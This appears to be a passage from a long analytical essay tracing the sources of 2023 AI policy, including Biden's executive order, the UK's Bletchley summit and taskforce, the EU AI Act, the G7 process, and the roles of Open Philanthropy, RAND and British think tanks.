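Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Matheny joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in the October article that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models impose costs on rich companies but not on small ones. Raji's objection is stronger against licences than against section 4.2, which exempted every general-purpose model then in existence and required reports rather than permission. A small company would have had to spend a great deal on computing before the order required anything of it.

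### Fellows in Congress and Buchanan's hiring

Open Philanthropy also funded people working in government through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it effectively created in 2022. Horizon pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported in October that Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader with AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, a supporter of licensing.

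Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because the fellows could help write laws that affected companies with ties to their funder. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme pursues no particular policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and does not direct fellows to particular offices. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity.

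The presence of fellows in Congress explains little about the order, because Congress did not write it. The article also mentions fellows at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. Section 4 gave Homeland Security several tasks, and a fellow there might have commented on a draft, but the article doesn't report that anyone did.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI from June 2023, was much more closely involved in the work. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found through freedom-of-information requests that Matheny, who worked at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, first brought Buchanan there, hiring him from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny had been the centre's founding director, and Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019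 and 2021.

Georgetown went on paying Buchanan's salary while he worked for the government, under a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow outside experts. The same law covers Horizon's fellows, but in Buchanan's case the government reimbursed Georgetown every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Buchanan told the Examiner that he followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner accepts that his ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated his views.

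The article is about export controls on chips and does not discuss the 2023 order. It is relevant here mainly because of the relationship between the two men. If Buchanan wanted technical help with rules for large models in the summer of 2023, he could have asked RAND, which his former boss now ran. The article reports no such request. If he did ask, RAND may have been helping an official do something he already wanted to do, because Buchanan had thought for years that advanced AI mattered for national security.

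### Civil rights, labour, immigration and federal use

Outside section 4, the evidence suggests that the text originated with other people, including some who strongly objected to Open Philanthropy's priorities. Under the order's principle on civil rights, the administration will build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, NIST's framework for managing AI risks and a February 2023 order on racial equity. Politicians like to cite their own previous work, but these citations are still better evidence of origin than anything available for most of section 4.2.

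Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, co-wrote the blueprint in 2022. The U.S. Senate (2023) listed him as a witness for a hearing on 8 March, along with Matheny and Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. That autumn, he told Politico that effective altruists' focus on cataclysmic AI risk was "speculative science fiction". Both sides of this dispute could find their concerns in the order, since White House officials could give each side its own section without deciding who was right.

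The hearing shows that policymakers in Washington listened to Venkatasubramanian and Givens, but not that either of them drafted anything for the order. White House staff continuing an existing policy seem to have written most of the civil rights language. Outside advocates such as Joy Buolamwini, who met Biden in June, may have helped keep it prominent.

The passages on the government's own use of AI probably have a similar origin. The civil rights principle calls for standards against unlawful discrimination that also cover the federal government. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the blueprint at the White House, condemned the order's repeal in the Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. The center noted in its introduction to her statement that the order had guided agencies on AI's risks to people's safety and rights. Her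 objection is only weak evidence that the blueprint shaped these passages, since she might have defended the order whoever wrote it. The order also promises to recruit technical staff and modernise the government's computers, which agencies would have wanted for their own reasons.

On labour, the order says that workers need "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". Unions are the obvious possible source of this wording. A committee report from AFGE, a union of federal employees, welcomes the order's directions on union involvement and mentions weekly meetings on AI at the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. But the report was written after Biden signed the order, and it is not evidence that AFGE had asked for this wording. Biden had long been an ally of organised labour, so his staff may have included it without anyone asking. That would be the kind of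 influence Dür describes in European farm policy, where officials anticipate what a powerful group wants.

The immigration language is the hardest to trace to a source. The order promises to attract the world's AI talent "not just to study, but to stay", so that future companies and technologies would be American. Technology companies and universities benefit from such a policy, and people worried about competition with China support it too. Because so many groups could have pushed for it, a match between the text and one group's wishes is almost no evidence that the group influenced it.

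Pirate Wires, in a critical account of Biden's AI team, doubts that everyone writing the policy agreed on how much priority to give American leadership. The order is consistent with that doubt, since it promises to bring in foreign engineers, protect workers from disruption, restrain dominant firms and keep the United States ahead, but gives little guidance on what to do when these aims conflict. Several offices probably added their own priorities to an order that was going to be issued anyway. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement explains those additions, although public alarm may have helped create the opportunity for them.

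### The president and *Mission: Impossible*

A film may also have contributed to Biden's concern, without any lobbyist or campaigner being involved. Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that he and the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, an AI takes over a submarine and kills the crew. If Biden was not already concerned about AI, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

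The New Daily's *AI's dangers* (2023), a column by Alan Kohler, quotes this remark. Kohler guesses that the film made Biden hurry his AI teams, but he gives no evidence, and the timing makes a large effect unlikely. Biden's science adviser had shown him the technology in March, and he had warned the chief executives about its dangers in May. The film reached American cinemas in July, when the voluntary commitments were nearly finished and the White House was about to announce that it was preparing an order. The film could have made Biden more impatient over the summer. But it's also an appealing story for an aide to tell a reporter, and Reed did not claim that the film changed the policy.

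### Clauses and their likely sources

The ratings below apply to the evidence for each source, whatever the importance of the clause.

| Clause | Likely source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of large models (4.2) | White House staff building on the July pledges, with drafts from RAND | Strong that RAND helped; weak on how much of its text survived |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | RAND or officials in contact with it | Moderate for a connection; weak on who chose the number |
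| Threshold of 10^23 for biological data | A biosecurity specialist, perhaps at RAND | Weak |
| Interim list of red-team tests | The voluntary commitments | Strong |
| Reports on computing clusters | RAND, the pause letter or others with the same idea | Weak for any one of them |
| Use of the Defense Production Act | Probably White House lawyers | Weak |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Trump's order of January 2021, extended to AI | Strong for the legal framework; weak for the extension |
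| Screening of synthetic genes (4.4) | Existing government guidance, with possible help from RAND | Moderate for the guidance; weak for RAND |
| Civil rights | The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and earlier equity policy | Strong |
| Federal use of AI | The blueprint, NIST's framework and agencies' own needs | Moderate |
| Labour | Unions, or staff who anticipated their wishes | Weak |
| Immigration | Technology companies, universities or national security advisers | Very weak |

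## Tracing the Bletchley summit and Britain's change of course

On 29 March 2023 British ministers published a white paper, a formal statement of proposed policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ten weeks later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The government published a dated text at almost every step in between, which makes the British case easier to trace than the American ones, although the most revealing account of Sunak's thinking contains a date that seems impossible.

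### One sentence in a white paper

In the white paper, the UK Government proposed a central team to track AI risks that no single regulator was responsible for. Its work would include "'high impact but low probability' risks", such as the danger of AI to biosecurity and existential risk from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Ministers also wrote that a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating a certain degree of risk.

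This short sentence shows that officials already knew the argument. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, welcomed it and looked forward to advising the government on the new team. Researchers worried about extinction therefore had a limited opportunity to influence policy before either open letter became news.

The white paper came out the day the *New York Times* covered the pause letter, so it can serve as a baseline for what ministers thought before the letters. By then the public had been using ChatGPT for four months, and ministers still saw existential risk as something to monitor. But a white paper takes months to write, so it may reflect the government's thinking in January better than its thinking at the end of March.

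### A private demonstration

Sunak had met Sam Altman before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Clarke's (2025) *Observer* profile, *Matt Clifford*, traces the meeting to the summer of 2022, when Reid Hoffman, an investor on OpenAI's board, showed the chatbot to Matt Clifford. Clifford was a venture capitalist who had just become chair of a new government agency for ambitious research. He asked the chatbot for a dialogue between God and the pope about AI, and the result astounded him. He then asked whether Hoffman had shown the tool to any governments, and Hoffman had not.

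Clifford arranged a meeting between Altman and Sunak, who would soon become prime minister. Several of Clarke's sources said that the technology impressed Sunak but that he did not immediately understand its implications. ChatGPT's public success that winter surprised him, and the government turned to Clifford for help.

That meeting gave better access than most lobbyists could hope for, but it led to no known policy. The contact became useful only after the public had the product. This counts against the idea that access alone moved Sunak. It better fits the mixed explanation, in which a public shock leads officials to seek advice from someone they already know.

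The test is not entirely fair, though. Sunak resigned as chancellor in July 2022 and became prime minister in late October, so he probably had no department to direct when he saw the demonstration. Seeing an impressive product is also different from hearing a warning about extinction.

### A taskforce for growth

The government first announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, in an update of its defence and foreign policy on 13 March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day, and the pause letter reached the newspapers two weeks after that, so neither can have caused the government to announce the taskforce.

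On 24 April ministers gave the taskforce £100 million. In the press release, UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they promised to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with pilots to begin within six months. They wanted Britain to have its own "sovereign" capabilities, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. They also called Britain a future "global standard bearer for AI safety", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the greatest capability the country could develop was the ability to make these systems safe and reliable.

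Safety was therefore part of the plan in April, but mainly as a condition for growth. *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce* (Pieters, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day, concluded that the primary motivation was to speed up the British economy. Effective altruists had good reason to notice a victory for their cause, but Pieters apparently did not see the announcement as one.

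The press release also announced that Clifford would advise Sunak and Donelan on the taskforce until it had a chair. This put a well-connected adviser in place five weeks before the extinction statement. The role gave him the opportunity to change the taskforce's purpose, but his appointment does not show that he did.

### Sunak's tone in May

Sunak began sounding more cautious in mid-May. On a trip to Japan for the G7 summit, he told reporters that AI needed "guardrails". LBC's *'Guardrails' will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023), a Press Association report from 18 May, described this as a hardening in tone. It named lost jobs and disinformation as the threats, and mentioned the popularity of ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and a plan by the telecoms company BT to cut up to 55,000 jobs. Sunak said that guardrails had been the government's approach all along,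 so the reporter may have given the word more weight than Sunak did.

On 24 May he met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to the official record, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce, which would now "advance approaches to AI safety" as well as improve public services.

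Existential risk had gone from one sentence about a future monitoring team to a subject that the prime minister discussed with three chief executives. That discussion took place six days before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, so the publicity around the statement cannot explain the change. The pause letter, Hinton's warnings and Altman's Senate testimony all came early enough to have contributed, as did anything that Clifford or the companies had already told Sunak in private.

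Sunak was apparently reconsidering regulation too. CryptoSlate's *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak considering new rules to regulate AI* summarises a *Guardian* report from 26 May that he was considering tightening the approach in the white paper, which was already out of date.

### The declaration that nobody had published

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the Downing Street meeting. After a polite discussion of the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to AI's risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said he wanted to know why the three men had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He also invited them to the safety summit, and they agreed to let British officials test new models before release.

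The declaration described matches the extinction statement, which was published on 30 May. TIME says only that the meeting took place in May, but it puts Sunak's 12 June speech about three weeks later, and the same three executives visited on 24 May, according to the official record. Either Sunak asked about the statement before it was published, or the story is wrong in some detail.

He could easily have seen the text early. The organisers collected signatures in private, and more than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. Any of them, or the executives' staff, could have shown it to a British official. The story requires only that the three men had already signed six days before publication and that somebody had told Downing Street.

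If that happened, the statement influenced Sunak on 24 May as a private document, and the headlines of 30 May had nothing to do with his question. The episode would then be evidence for private influence. It would also count slightly against the explanation that credits ChatGPT alone, because somebody had to write the statement and persuade three rival executives to sign it.

Alternatively, the two sources may have combined memories from different weeks. TIME published its story almost 20 months after the meeting, when the extinction statement was famous. Someone who remembered Sunak asking these men about catastrophe could have connected his question to the statement without noticing that the dates conflict. Both sources could have made this mistake, particularly if they had discussed the meeting with each other since.

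The summit's date in TIME's account raises the same suspicion. The account says Sunak invited the executives to a summit that Britain was planning for November, but the government gave no date when it announced the summit in June, according to Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). Ministers announced the month on 24 August, in a release that Bletchley Park (2023) reproduces. The reporter may have added "November" for his readers, so the detail does not show that Sunak never mentioned a summit in May.

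If the memory is a merged one, Sunak's worry on 24 May would not have come from the extinction statement in any form, and the publicity of April and early May would be a more likely source. He might also have asked his question later, after reading about the statement in the newspapers, in which case the question would support the public-alarm explanation.

Sunak is less likely to have meant some other text. None of the three had signed the pause letter, and it did not rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An earlier declaration with all three signatures would probably be well known by now. If one did exist, its relevance to public alarm would depend on whether Sunak had read it in a newspaper or in a briefing.

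The official record from 24 May mentions no declaration, but this is only weak evidence that Sunak did not ask the question. Suppose, for illustration, that if he did ask it, there was a 0.9 chance that officials would leave it out of a press notice because the statement was still confidential. If he did not ask it, the notice would certainly not have mentioned it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9, so even odds that he asked would fall only to 9 to 10.

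An early look at the text seems somewhat more likely than a merged memory, because it could have happened easily and the organisers were certainly circulating the statement that month. The briefing note that officials prepared for Sunak before the meeting could settle the question, as could the dates when the Center for AI Safety received the three signatures.

### Eight days in June

The invitation matters more than the question about the declaration. If Sunak invited the executives on 24 May to a summit, he had decided to hold one before the extinction statement came out, so the publicity cannot have caused the decision. If the sources also put the invitation in the wrong week, he could have made the decision in the eight days between the statement and the announcement of the summit on 7 June.

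A government could decide to announce an international summit within eight days, though it could not organise one in that time. Sunak also had a suitable occasion, because he was in Washington and would see President Biden the next day. The missing date is equally consistent with a hurried decision and with a careful one that depended on other leaders' diaries.

In its announcement, the UK Government said that dozens of experts had warned "last week" that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. British ministers used this extinction statement to justify their policy, whereas Biden mentioned neither letter when he presented the voluntary commitments. This is some of the best evidence that public alarm influenced British policy, but it is not conclusive, because a government that had already decided in mid-May to hold a summit would also have been glad to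 cite the warning.

Observers thought alarm about AI had prompted Sunak to announce the summit. Sanchez Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" him into action. In October, ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) recalled that policymakers had been "in a state of panic" when he announced it. If there was panic, it did not extend to new laws. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government as "keenly light touch" just after the statement appeared.

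Sunak gave the warnings some credit in his speech of 12 June, which TIME quotes, saying that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". By then he had heard from pioneers both in public and in his cabinet room, so the remark is consistent with either public warnings or private influence. But it suggests that he was responding more to experts than to voters, few of whom considered AI an important issue.

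### Hogarth's essay and the taskforce's new purpose

In April, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* about the race to build what he called "God-like AI". He warned that such AI could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and urged governments and developers to slow down. On 18 June the government made him chair of the taskforce.

Hogarth's essay tried to persuade the public, and he then became an insider. The April press release about the taskforce shows little sign of his argument. By the time Hogarth took the job, Sunak had already raised existential threats with the companies, announced the summit and secured a promise of early access to models. Hogarth's appointment was therefore more a result of the change of course than a cause of it, unless he had been advising Downing Street informally since the spring.

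Once in the post, Ian Hogarth helped change the taskforce. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* hardly mentions the plan to buy AI for public services.

| Date in 2023 | How the government described the taskforce |
|---|---|
| 24 April | It would build sovereign capability, bring AI into public services and help the economy grow, with safe and reliable models. |
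| 24 May | It would help improve public services and advance approaches to AI safety for use internationally. |
| 18 June | A key focus would be "cutting-edge safety research" before the summit. |
| 7 September | It became the Frontier AI Taskforce. |

Hogarth wrote on Twitter that £100 million was the most any nation had committed to AI safety, but it was the same £100 million that ministers had promised in April for infrastructure and procurement. Sunak could change the taskforce's purpose without asking the Treasury for more money or Parliament for a new law. Because the change required so little, a modest amount of alarm or a few persuasive advisers might have been enough to bring it about.

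Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and in Conjecture, an AI safety company. The government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The sale would address his financial interest, but it would not make him neutral about the risk of human extinction from AI, and Sunak probably did not want him to be.

The companies had more say over how the testing would work than over whether it happened. According to TIME, British officials asked for the models' weights after the June speech, and the companies refused. The officials gave up because they could run most of their tests through a chat interface, and they later admitted in private that asking had been a mistake. They also worried that the companies could watch the tests. In a later compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter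 classified information. Officials simply carrying out the companies' wishes would not have asked for the weights, but these officials needed the companies' cooperation and settled for much less than they had requested.

### Sympathetic advisers and a briefing at No 10

Politico Europe made the fullest case for private influence in its September 2023 article *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites it in arguing that concern about existential risk often eclipsed the material harms of corporate control over AI. Despite its title, the Politico article credits public alarm as well as private influence. Hogarth's essay and the two open letters fed a media frenzy that led Sunak to say he was "looking very carefully" at such risks. Advisers sympathetic to effective altruism and Sunak's contact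 with the companies' leaders also pushed those risks up the agenda.

Most of the links in the article are real, but many came too late to explain the summit. Three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, had funding from effective altruist donors, but the government did not announce them until September. The Cambridge professor David Krueger, who had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, joined the taskforce at about the same time. Krueger and these organisations benefited from the change of course, and they probably affected what the taskforce did next.

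The earlier links are fewer. Since April, one of Krueger's doctoral students had advised the technology department and Clifford had advised on the taskforce. At an effective altruism conference in London in June, Clifford urged people who cared about AI safety to join the government. He told them that most people in policy did not know arguments familiar to almost everyone in the room, and that hyping apocalyptic risks was usually a poor way to persuade them. He is unlikely to have said this if he thought the government had already accepted the movement's ideas. His advice is also hard to reconcile with the theory that alarming letters persuaded ministers.

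A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced its AI policy and said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". The first claim is weak evidence, as official denials usually are. The second is more careful, because Clifford could be outside the movement's core and still share some of its concerns, which is all that Politico Europe needed to show.

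The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that former civil servants set up in 2020, had unusually direct access to the prime minister's staff. Its main funder was an organisation founded by Jaan Tallinn, who had signed the pause letter. In July, CLTR and the Centre for the Governance of AI worked with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper about regulating the most advanced, or "frontier", models. CLTR then presented the paper at No 10. The prime minister's special advisers on AI attended, along with a director and a deputy director from the technology department, according to a memo that Politico Europe obtained.

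The memo is good evidence that the briefing took place, but the briefing cannot explain the decision to hold a summit, because Sunak had announced one in June. It might explain why the government decided in September to devote the summit to frontier AI, though the evidence for this is mixed, because the June announcement had already mentioned "frontier" systems, as the Inquirer reported. CLTR or the companies may have supplied the word earlier, or officials may have picked it up from the general discussion.

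The government did not adopt the paper's most controversial idea, licences for the most powerful models. Four months after the paper appeared, Sunak said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate" (Institute for Government, 2023). Unlike Biden, he had a majority in the legislature and could have tried to pass a licensing law. The lack of licences in Britain is therefore better evidence against strong influence by the think tanks than their absence from Biden's order is against strong influence by RAND.

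Two Cambridge researchers described the think tanks' influence differently. Haydn Belfield, who considers himself an effective altruist, said that such groups had petitioned the government for years and that he was not sure they had got any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he told Politico Europe. Luke Kemp, who does not belong to the movement, said there had "definitely been a push" to place people from existential-risk organisations in policymaking jobs.

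Both can be right. Belfield had a motive to play down his friends' influence in an article that criticised it, but his argument has some force: if the lobbying stayed roughly constant, it cannot by itself explain a sudden change in May. The placements could still explain why officials had people to call when they changed their minds. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the think tank's response to the white paper, said that much had happened since March and listed "heightened concern around societal-scale risks from AI" among the major developments. Even a group with access to No 10 presented the change as a reaction to events, though telling the government otherwise would have been undiplomatic.

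### What the organisers say about Sunak's motives

Several people can claim some credit for the summit. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, calls it Sunak's "brainchild". Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, a biography of Sunak's adviser on AI, credits de Zoete with leading the British approach, including the summit and the AI Safety Institute. Clifford served as the prime minister's representative. These claims are compatible, since Sunak could have had the idea and the others carried it out. A short biography on an employer's website is good evidence of de Zoete's job but weak evidence of where the idea came from.

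Clifford was modest about his own part, saying in an interview after the summit, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, that he had worked on it for only ten weeks. Ministers announced the date and venue on 24 August, ten weeks before the summit. Clifford had advised on the taskforce earlier, but running the summit was a separate job that began well after Sunak promised to host it.

Clifford attributed much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was "a limited window of time to act", and that Britain was small and nimble enough to do things other AI powers could not. He also told ChinaTalk that having DeepMind in Britain mattered a great deal because it gave politicians access to people like Hassabis. This supports the case for private influence, though not through a campaign, because ministers learned about AI from a company that happened to be in London. Clifford had reasons to praise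 Sunak, who had appointed him, and both men have since taken roles at Anthropic, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*.

Clifford's explanation also points to a motive that has little to do with fear, which is that leading an international effort on safety would give Britain a distinctive role. Britain had left the European Union in 2020, so it had no vote on the EU's AI Act, and it could not compete with American companies in building the largest models. On the day of the announcement, ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Five days later he was preparing to tell technology leaders that he wanted Britain to be the intellectual and geographical home of AI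 regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023).

Ambition explains some features of the policy that alarm does not. Sunak chose a summit, which would make Britain visible abroad without restricting its AI industry, whereas a frightened prime minister might have proposed rules for companies at home. In an article shortly before the summit, Clifford said that British leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment. O'Malley thinks that Sunak was also trying to secure a political legacy. The other countries noticed the ambition. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that the American government was unwilling to give up much of a leadership role to Britain.

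But Sunak had this ambition before he worried about extinction in public. In the March white paper, ministers wrote about building British influence in AI, and in April they wanted the country to be a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. That ambition can explain why he took an opportunity to lead, but not why the opportunity appeared in May or June. He needed other governments to want a summit on safety, and they were more likely to come once famous scientists had said that AI could kill everyone.

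The government gave different explanations at different times for what triggered its change of course. In June, Sunak cited the pioneers of AI. In October, he said the intelligence agencies' warnings about weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation had compelled him to speak, according to a summary of his speech in *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*. He also called losing control of AI an unlikely but extreme case and told people not to lose sleep over it. In November, in the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

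Of these explanations, the intelligence warnings would most challenge the choice between public alarm and private influence, because they could have arisen without campaigners or company executives. If the agencies briefed Sunak before 24 May, he could have formed his view of AI from advice within government and used the extinction statement only to explain it to the public. But if they briefed him over the summer, they may have been answering questions that the open letters or Clifford had led him to ask. The agencies' papers from that spring are likely to stay secret for decades.

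## Would ChatGPT alone have been enough?

The simplest explanation of the year's policies is that a new technology shocked governments, and they responded. British ministers gave this explanation when they called the release of ChatGPT a Sputnik moment, and Levy gives it for the American order: "This all happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world."

There is a strong argument that ChatGPT alone would have been enough. Officials could try the chatbots themselves, so nobody had to persuade them that something had changed. Several governments were already preparing rules for AI. Italy and China acted on chatbots without any apparent help from people worried about extinction, who had been publishing letters since at least 2015 with little effect until ChatGPT came out.

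Biden's introduction to ChatGPT fits this account. According to Quartz, he had just given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts when Arati Prabhakar brought her laptop to the Oval Office, so he asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit between Springsteen's New Jersey and his own Delaware. They then had it explain the case as if to a first grader. The medal ceremony was on 21 March, so the demonstration probably took place in the week before newspapers covered the pause letter. Fortune reported that over the following months the Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings and the president's science council discussed it at two more.

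But Levy's sentence could be true even if the ChatGPT-alone explanation is false, because ChatGPT caused much of the campaigning. *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, links the launch to the growth in lobbying. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes safety organisations that saw a policy window opening and worked hard to use it. If ChatGPT prompted a letter and the letter persuaded a minister to act, ChatGPT caused the policy, but the letter was still necessary. Nobody can observe a 2023 with chatbots but without the letters and advisers, though some governments and years came closer to that than others.

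### What was already under way

The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT was released. The blueprint is not binding. It sets out five principles, including protection from discrimination by algorithms and the option to deal with a person instead of a machine. In December 2022, Biden signed the Advancing American AI Act, which requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI.

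Left to themselves, officials would probably have turned this work into an order on civil rights and the government's own software. The White House budget office issued rules of that type in March 2024. They require agencies to test AI in real conditions and to have it independently evaluated when it affects people's rights or safety, according to the Center for American Progress' *The White House*. ChatGPT may have helped by making agencies pay attention. In 2020 the same office had told agencies to describe the laws that let them regulate AI, and they generally failed to comply, though the health department did.

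NIST's risk framework, published in January 2023, comes closer to the subject of the letters. Congress had ordered it in a law passed two years earlier, and NIST wrote most of it before ChatGPT came out. The framework is voluntary, but it advises organisations to safely halt development of a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. So American officials had published advice on halting dangerous AI two months before the pause letter. This does not show what they would have written without advocates, because the Future of Life Institute was among the groups that had commented on NIST's plans.

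The European Commission had already proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, which left no obvious place for a model with many possible uses. Member states had noticed this gap before ChatGPT was released. Their common position, adopted on 6 December 2022 after months of negotiation, covered general-purpose AI.

Without lobbying, Europe would still have passed its AI law after ChatGPT and would still have had to fit chatbots into it. The White House would still have issued something on discrimination and federal software. It is doubtful whether ChatGPT alone would have led to reports on large training runs, tests for dangerous abilities, and a summit about those abilities.

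### Italy and China

Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary ban on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. The press had reported on the pause letter two days earlier, but the authority based the ban on privacy law, not on the risk of extinction or tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had leaked some users' data on 20 March, had given people too little information about its use of their data, and had no way to check users' ages. The authority also saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train a model. It let the service return on 28 April, after OpenAI added notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

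Campaigners elsewhere had similar complaints. *Civil Society Groups Urge Swift Action to Protect People from Risks* (Kim, 2023) reported on the day of the ban that groups in the United States and Europe were pressing authorities to act on ChatGPT.

In April, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and the final rules took effect on 15 August. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies were releasing their own chatbots that spring. Providers had to uphold "core socialist values" and use lawful training data. If their service could sway public opinion, they also had to undergo a security assessment before release, mainly to check for content the state dislikes. The regulator could draw on its rules for deepfakes, which it had approved days before ChatGPT appeared.

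Italy and China show that a government could regulate chatbots within months without a campaign about extinction. They are weaker evidence about what a government would choose to regulate without one. Italy's privacy authority would have found privacy problems even if its staff had worried about human extinction, and the Chinese government controlled speech long before chatbots.

### Europe and the G7

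The European Parliament was already considering the AI Act when the pause letter came out. On 17 April, twelve members working on the bill replied with an open letter of their own. They found some of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they asked Biden and the president of the European Commission to call a global summit. Few records from 2023 link an open letter to politicians' actions so directly. But this one links the pause letter to the request for a summit, not to changes in the bill, which the Parliament would have had to amend anyway.

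The amendments passed on 14 June. They would require developers of foundation models to test their models extensively, reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and summarise the copyrighted material they trained on. The amendments do not mention extinction, but they would also require "corrigibility", a word hardly anybody would learn by using ChatGPT. The term comes from AI safety research and describes a system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

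Leicht confirms that safety advocates were pushing for rules on general-purpose AI in the act. Companies pushed the other way. TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* used documents to show that OpenAI tried to weaken the act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. The law that negotiators agreed on in December 2023 required tests of the most powerful models and set its computing threshold at a tenth of the American order's. Private influence helped shape those rules, but because both sides lobbied, it is hard to say whether it made them stricter or weaker overall.

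The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started its Hiroshima process on generative AI in May 2023. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2025) counts it among the first international initiatives on generative AI, along with the Bletchley summit. The leaders' communiqué of 20 May listed topics such as copyright, disinformation and transparency, roughly what one would expect from politicians who had only recently become aware of chatbots.

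By 30 October the G7 had a code of conduct asking companies to test whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or copy themselves. The first agenda did not mention these dangers. Between the two texts, the extinction statement appeared, and the White House published a very similar list in the voluntary commitments after consulting Japan and other G7 members. ChatGPT had been available throughout, so the change in the agenda counts against the explanation that ChatGPT alone was enough. The change does not show which advisers or companies first circulated the list.

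### Congress and Downing Street

Congress had as much advice as anyone, some of it from Horizon's fellows. Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI between September and December 2023. The guests included Altman, Musk and Gates, and one of the last forums was about doomsday scenarios. But Congress passed no comprehensive AI law that year or in the next two.

Congress and the White House are a better-matched pair than Italy and China, because members of Congress had used the same chatbots as White House staff, read the same letters and met many of the same executives. The two institutions differed mainly in how many people had to agree. Biden could sign an order by himself and Sunak could announce a summit, whereas most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. ChatGPT was not enough to produce a law in Congress, even combined with two famous letters and the many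 fellows working there.

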